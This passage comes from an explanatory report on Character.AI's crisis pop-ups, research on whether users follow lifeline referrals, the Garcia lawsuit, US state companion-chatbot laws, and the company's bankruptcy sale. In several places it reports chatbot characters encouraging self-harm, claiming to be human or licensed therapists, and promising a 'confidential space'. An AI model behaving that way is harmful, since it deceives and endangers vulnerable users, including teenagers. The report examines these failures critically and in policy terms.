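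Horwitz noted that the circumstances of the chats were unclear, and neither the complaint nor his account records whether a pop-up appeared in any of them. The user who mentioned self-harm had written the kind of message that the company said it would detect, so a missing pop-up would be a clear failure. In the first exchange, the user reportedly complained about their looks and the dangerous language came from the character, so whether the system should have caught it depends on what the company meant by "content". In both cases a pop-up would have been a poor remedy, because the harm came from the character's reply, which would have stayed on the screen beside the lifeline number.

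Character.AI did not immediately respond to Horwitz, but had previously said that it prioritises user safety. A day later, in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, Oberoi (2026) reported in Android Authority that an attempt to reproduce the behaviour had failed. Oberoi doesn't give the number of chats, the wording or the characters, or say whether a pop-up appeared. The company had added crisis tools and closed open-ended chat to minors by then, so the app may well have improved. But a few normal conversations in October 2026 can't show what happened in 2025, especially if harmful replies appear only once in thousands of chats.

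The suit was still pending on 9 October 2026, and the company filed for bankruptcy later that month. The bankruptcy probably makes any penalties against the company harder to collect, though the founders remain individual defendants.

### Do people use the lifeline?

A well-timed pop-up can still fail if the user closes it. Tech companies were already referring users to crisis lines when Jaroszewski and colleagues ran their trial on Koko in 2017, but few people had checked whether users followed the referrals.

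The researchers randomly assigned 39,450 new users to two groups. Over about six weeks, the system flagged 1,580 of them as possibly in crisis and showed them all a list of crisis services for their country and problem. The control group then went back to the app. The other group had to say how likely they were to try the services, and only 21.8% chose "very likely".

Users who were less keen could pick a reason from a menu. The most common were that they "just want to chat" or that their thoughts were "too intense". The app then tried to correct misconceptions. For example, it told users who feared that a call would bring the police that this happens in fewer than 1% of cases.

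Several hours later, the researchers asked everyone whether they had used any of the services. The extra step was associated with a 23% increase in use. That is encouraging for such a small addition, but the data were self-reported, only 41.3% of participants answered, and those who didn't were slightly more likely to be at high risk. One of the researchers had also co-founded Koko. More importantly for Character.AI, both groups saw the referrals. The trial therefore shows that helping people past their doubts can work better than only listing services, but it didn't test whether a list works better than nothing. From the company's description, Character.AI's pop-up was closer to what the control group saw.

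Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues (2024) built on the idea in *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)*. Their tool uses simple if-then rules to address people's reasons for not contacting services such as 988. But trials remain scarce. Of the 24 studies in *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a 2026 review, only three tested messages sent to people whom researchers had identified as at risk from what they wrote online. The largest had 1,403 participants.

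The evidence from chatbot users is thinner and more discouraging. Zuromski and colleagues, who work for the helpline Crisis Text Line, cite interviews with adults who had turned to chatbots during a crisis. The chatbots had referred them to a crisis line, but none reported using one, and some found the referral distressing. People who choose to tell a chatbot may be the ones who don't want to call anyone, so these interviews don't show that referrals never work. The review found no research on whether young people use the services that chatbots recommend.

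It suggests a "warm handoff", where the chatbot connects the user directly to a human counsellor. Users wouldn't have to leave the app and dial a number, but a counsellor would have to be available, and companies would have to settle who is responsible if the connection fails. Some services already let users contact a crisis line from inside the chat. According to the review, text-based crisis services staffed by humans reduce distress in the short term, but there isn't enough evidence to say whether they reduce suicidal thoughts or behaviour.

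The California law *CA SB243* now requires crisis notifications in companion chatbots, so it would be useful to know how many people act on them. The companies can count how many users see a pop-up and how many follow it to a helpline, but outside researchers have no access to those records.

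## What courts, regulators and legislatures required

No US state had a law on companion chatbots when Character.AI announced its three measures in late 2024. By September 2026 twelve states had passed one, and several of the new duties resemble what the company was already doing voluntarily. Garcia's lawsuit instead raised the question of whether older law already made a company liable for how it designed such an app.

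### The Garcia ruling

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused to dismiss most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025). At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim. Her order therefore does not establish what happened to Setzer, but it is a useful guide to how a court might treat warnings and disclaimers.

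The defendants' main argument was that the First Amendment protects what the characters say. Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that point. She drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether anyone makes an expressive choice when a website uses a language model to decide what to remove. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, called Conway's analysis cursory and argued that the First Amendment had barred similar claims against other media for decades. The analysis is short, but Conway postponed deciding whether a chatbot's output is speech.

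Conway also treated the app as a product where a claim concerned its design rather than the ideas expressed in it. Her examples included the lack of age checks, the characters' human mannerisms and users' inability to exclude indecent content. Notices, crisis pop-ups and timers are also design features, so by her reasoning a plaintiff could sue over a missing or broken one without objecting to anything a character said.

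On the failure-to-warn claim, the defendants argued that Garcia hadn't shown that she monitored her son's use of technology or routinely read software warnings. Judge Conway knew of no rule requiring her to show this, and found it enough that Garcia alleged she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the dangers. The December 2024 notice would not have warned her of those dangers, since it doesn't mention dependence or self-harm.

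The deception claim is more relevant to the notice. Garcia alleged that characters insisted they were real people, that some posed as licensed therapists, and that her son believed the characters were real. Conway found these allegations specific enough for the claim to proceed, although she noted that Garcia never alleged her son believed the therapist characters were licensed. Conway didn't mention the small line telling users that characters make everything up when she analyzed the two claims, so companies did not learn whether a plainer line would have protected them.

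She dismissed only the claim for emotional distress, because the alleged conduct was aimed at Setzer rather than his mother and involved no physical contact.

In January 2026 the company settled five lawsuits alleging that its chatbots had contributed to teenagers' suicides, according to Novara Media's *Chatbot Firm Linked to Teen Suicide Wants to Sell Private Chats* (2026). *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) notes that the Garcia case formally ended in October. No court decided whether the characters' output is speech, whether the app was defective or whether it caused Setzer's death.

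The settlement also left open whether a disclaimer defeats a claim of deception. Pennsylvania has since raised a version of that question by suing over a character named Emilie, which allegedly claimed to be a medical professional and had more than 45,000 user interactions by mid-April 2026. According to the law firm Dechert, the company argues that prominent disclaimers accompany every chat, so a user who knows the conversation is fiction can't reasonably claim to have relied on it. That argument seems stronger against a user seeking damages for bad advice than against a state enforcing its medical licensing law, because a state can object to a false claim to be a doctor even if nobody believes it.

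### New York and California

New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025 and California's SB 243 on 1 January 2026, according to LexBlog. The table compares the laws' main requirements with what Character.AI had announced by the end of 2024.

| | Character.AI, end of 2024 | New York | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI disclosure | Permanent notice in every chat | At the start of an interaction, but no more than once a day | Whenever a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, and always for known minors |
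| Periodic reminder | After an hour, about time spent | At least every three hours, that the user isn't talking to a human | At least every three hours for known minors, that the chatbot is AI and that they should take a break |
| Crisis protocol | Pop-up "in certain cases" | Reasonable efforts to detect suicidal language and refer the user to crisis services | Referral to crisis services, plus measures to stop the chatbot producing suicide or self-harm content |
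| Reporting | None | None | Protocol published online, and annual reports to the state from July 2027 |
| Enforcement | None | Attorney general, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day | Injured users can sue for $1,000 per violation, or their actual damages if higher |

Both states made the crisis pop-up, previously voluntary, a condition of offering a companion chatbot. California's SB 243 also covers the character's own replies, so a company that shows the lifeline number next to a message encouraging self-harm has met only part of the law's requirements. Neither law sets a minimum accuracy for detection, so a regulator or plaintiff would have to argue that a system as inconsistent as the one Futurism tested in 2024 falls short.

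California will require operators to send annual reports to its Office of Suicide Prevention, part of the state health department, according to Davis Polk, another law firm. Operators will have to state how many times they referred users to crisis services. That would be the first regular public count of these referrals, but it won't include how many people then called.

The periodic reminders that New York and California require are less impressive. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies, put average use of Character.AI at two hours a day in an October 2026 court filing. Someone who spent those two hours in one sitting would never reach a three-hour reminder, but would see the company's own reminder after the first hour. New York's reminder does at least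 repeat the more basic fact that the user is talking to software. California's applies only to users whom the operator knows to be minors, and Character.AI had closed open-ended chat to minors five weeks before the law took effect, so the requirement covered almost nobody on the app.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed a shorter interval of two hours. Under its draft rules, human-like AI services would prompt both adults and minors to take a break after that much continuous use.

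### Twelve state laws

The fullest comparison of state companion chatbot laws is *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, by the lawyers Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026). On 1 September 2026 they counted three laws in force, in New York, California and Hawaii. Nine more were due to take effect in 2027, in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. Metaverse Law's *AI Companion Chatbot Regulations* gives 1 October 2026 for Connecticut, perhaps because parts of that act start on different dates.

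*AI Companion Legislation in the United States* (2026), which also counts twelve, says the companion laws are new in treating the relationship that a chatbot simulates as the source of the risk. Most earlier AI laws dealt with particular outputs or uses, such as deepfakes or automated hiring.

All twelve require disclosure that the user is talking to an AI, and a protocol for detecting and responding to suicidal language. All except New York and Rhode Island add duties towards minors, which typically include blocking sexual content, giving parents controls, and taking reasonable steps against features that maximise engagement or make a child emotionally dependent. That last duty affects a product's design much more than anything Character.AI announced in 2024.

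A few states addressed problems that a notice or a pop-up can't fix. Washington will require companies to prevent chatbots from expressly claiming to be human to any user, while several other states forbid such claims only to minors. A rule like Washington's would have covered the "Mental Health Helper" character that Garcia's tester encountered. Such a rule is hard to follow on a site where users write the characters, because the company has to override the role a chatbot has been given.

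Oregon's law requires companies to use clinical best practices to decide what further help a chatbot gives users who keep expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources. This covers users who close a crisis message and continue the conversation, as testers did on Character.AI. Colorado and Georgia require an escalation procedure for repeated or severe signs of crisis.

Connecticut has the strictest law, which bars companies from offering a companion chatbot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. Most of the other laws require reasonable measures to prevent harm, so a company can comply even if those measures sometimes fail. Because language models are unpredictable, a company could read Connecticut's test as a reason to exclude minors altogether.

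### Federal action

The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots and child safety on 11 September 2025. AI Standard of Care's *Companion Chatbots* lists seven recipients of the agency's orders, including Character Technologies, Meta, OpenAI and Snap. The orders require companies to hand over information about how they evaluate the safety of their companion chatbots. They don't accuse a company of breaking the law or require it to change anything.

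A coalition of state attorneys general sent a letter to 13 companies, including Character Technologies, asking for safety testing, recall procedures and clear warnings to consumers, according to the State of Connecticut. The letter had no legal force of its own. In asking for recall procedures, the coalition treated harmful chatbots like other defective products.

Congress could also weaken the state rules by passing the KIDS Act, which would replace state regulation of AI chatbots with federal standards. In May 2026, 44 attorneys general opposed the bill, arguing that federal law should be "a floor, not a ceiling", as the California Attorney General's *Don't Call It Kids' Safety if Kids Aren't Safe* (2026) put it.

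### How much should the law demand?

Americans for Responsible Innovation thinks disclosure and crisis messages aren't enough. It wants companies to owe users a duty of care and to test their chatbots for safety. A duty of care would cover harms that lawmakers didn't foresee. A company couldn't defend itself by pointing to a notice and a timer if it knew its characters were still encouraging teenagers to hurt themselves.

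Conway's ruling suggests that ordinary negligence law may already impose a similar duty. She found that by releasing the app the defendants had created a foreseeable risk that they could control, and so, on Garcia's allegations, owed a duty to reduce it or take precautions. But families can usually enforce that duty only after someone has been hurt, and at great expense, whereas required testing would come before the harm. This case also settled before anyone worked out which precautions would have been enough.

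The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, prefers transparency, targeted safeguards and parental controls to bans. Its *AI Companions Risk Over Regulation with State Legislation* (2025) compares fears about addictive companions with decades of similar fears about television, video games and social media. The comparison is a fair warning against legislating in a panic, but it is less reassuring about companion apps themselves. Most of the apps in De Freitas's audit responded with something close to an objection when users tried to leave, which a television doesn't do.

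The think tank's argument about precision is stronger. A company can follow a rule like "Tell users every three hours that this is AI", and a regulator can check that it does. "Take reasonable care" is vague, and a nervous company might respond by refusing any conversation about suicide, including honest ones. The two camps also disagree about whom they are protecting. Transparency and parental controls suit families who know about the app, but the parents who sued in 2024 did not know about it.

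### Closing open-ended chat to minors

In October 2025, Character.AI decided to close open-ended chat to under-18s, which neither New York nor California required. Until the ban began, it limited them to two hours a day and planned to lower that cap over the following weeks. Users couldn't dismiss this limit with a click, as they could the one-hour reminder.

The company attributed the decision to news reports and questions from regulators, including questions about how open-ended chat affects teenagers even when content filters work perfectly. It had introduced a separate model for teenagers to make the content safer, and was now conceding that safer content might not be enough. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the company called the steps "extraordinary" and in many respects "more conservative than our peers". Deniz Demir, its head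 of safety engineering, told the ABA Journal that removals began in the US and then extended to other countries.

Legal pressure probably mattered at least as much as any change of heart. Conway had let Garcia's case proceed in May, the FTC had demanded information in September, and California's governor had signed SB 243 about two weeks before the announcement. The company was shedding much of its legal risk by giving up a small part of its audience.

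Meetali Jain, whose Tech Justice Law Project represented Garcia, welcomed the change but objected that it kept the design features that make people, including adults, emotionally dependent. She also worried about how teenagers would be affected by suddenly losing a companion they relied on. Her first objection is hard to answer, because the ban did not change how the characters behaved for the users who remained, and Pennsylvania's case over Emilie came afterwards. Still, if the main concern is children, keeping them out protects them more reliably than redesigning millions of user-written characters, provided the company can tell who is a child.

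### Bankruptcy and auction

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month while defending itself against lawsuits and investigations, according to *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026). Investors had once valued it at more than $1 billion.

The company split its assets in two. Disney offered $20 million for a non-exclusive licence to some of the technology, which includes training and safety code but no user data. The other part consisted of the app, the brand, the AI models and the users' accounts. On 14 November the company chose an opening bidder for these, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, registered in Delaware the day before. The company tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but Judge Brendan Shannon made it reveal the name. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves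 of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that the backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

Forty-two attorneys general opposed the terms of the sale. Much of their concern was about privacy, since it covered the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. People had told therapist characters about self-harm and eating disorders, and the US Trustee's filing quotes a character assuring a user that it was "a safe, confidential space". That assurance was as unreliable as a character's claim to be human, and far more people probably believed it. The US Trustee appointed a consumer privacy ombudsman on 18 November to advise the court.

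At the auction on 1 December, Smirks and Pangs won the app with a bid worth more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company said that the buyer would not receive under-18s' accounts or data. This meets one of the states' main objections, but it depends on the company knowing which accounts belong to minors. If a 14-year-old had signed up as an adult and the company's age checks had missed it, the buyer would still receive that account. Jones also notes that deleting children's chats doesn't remove whatever the models learned from them.

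As of 6 December 2026, the court had not approved either sale. The judge had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete both deals around the end of the month.

### Must the buyer keep the safety measures?

The contract that Smirks and Pangs signed on 16 November contained no such obligation. Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the company's promises in the contract about user consent and age checks lapse when the sale closes, and that the buyer committed to no privacy or safety rules after that. The contract also called for a court order that would not impose duties on the buyer without its agreement. Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that 39 states and the District of Columbia had set nine conditions in October for anyone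 taking over the platform and its data, and that none of them appeared in the template for this contract.

The parties may have changed the terms at the auction. The company's announcement describes the buyer as "committed to maintaining the high safety and privacy standards" of the platform, but that statement is much less binding than a condition in a court order.

State law gives users firmer protection because it applies to whoever runs the app. California's law, for example, covers anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in the state. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the attorneys general also argued in court that the platform can't be transferred without the safeguards that companion-chatbot laws require. A new owner would therefore have to keep some form of AI disclosure and a working crisis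 referral, at least in the states whose laws are in force.

The one-hour reminder has no such backing. Under the New York and California laws, a new owner could drop it and remind New Yorkers every three hours instead. Those laws would also let the owner allow teenagers back into open-ended chat, subject to California's rules for minors, though doing so could be risky in Connecticut, which has a stricter test. Unless Judge Shannon writes the ban on open-ended chat for under-18s into the sale order or the buyer agrees to it in the final contract, the new owner will decide whether to keep it.
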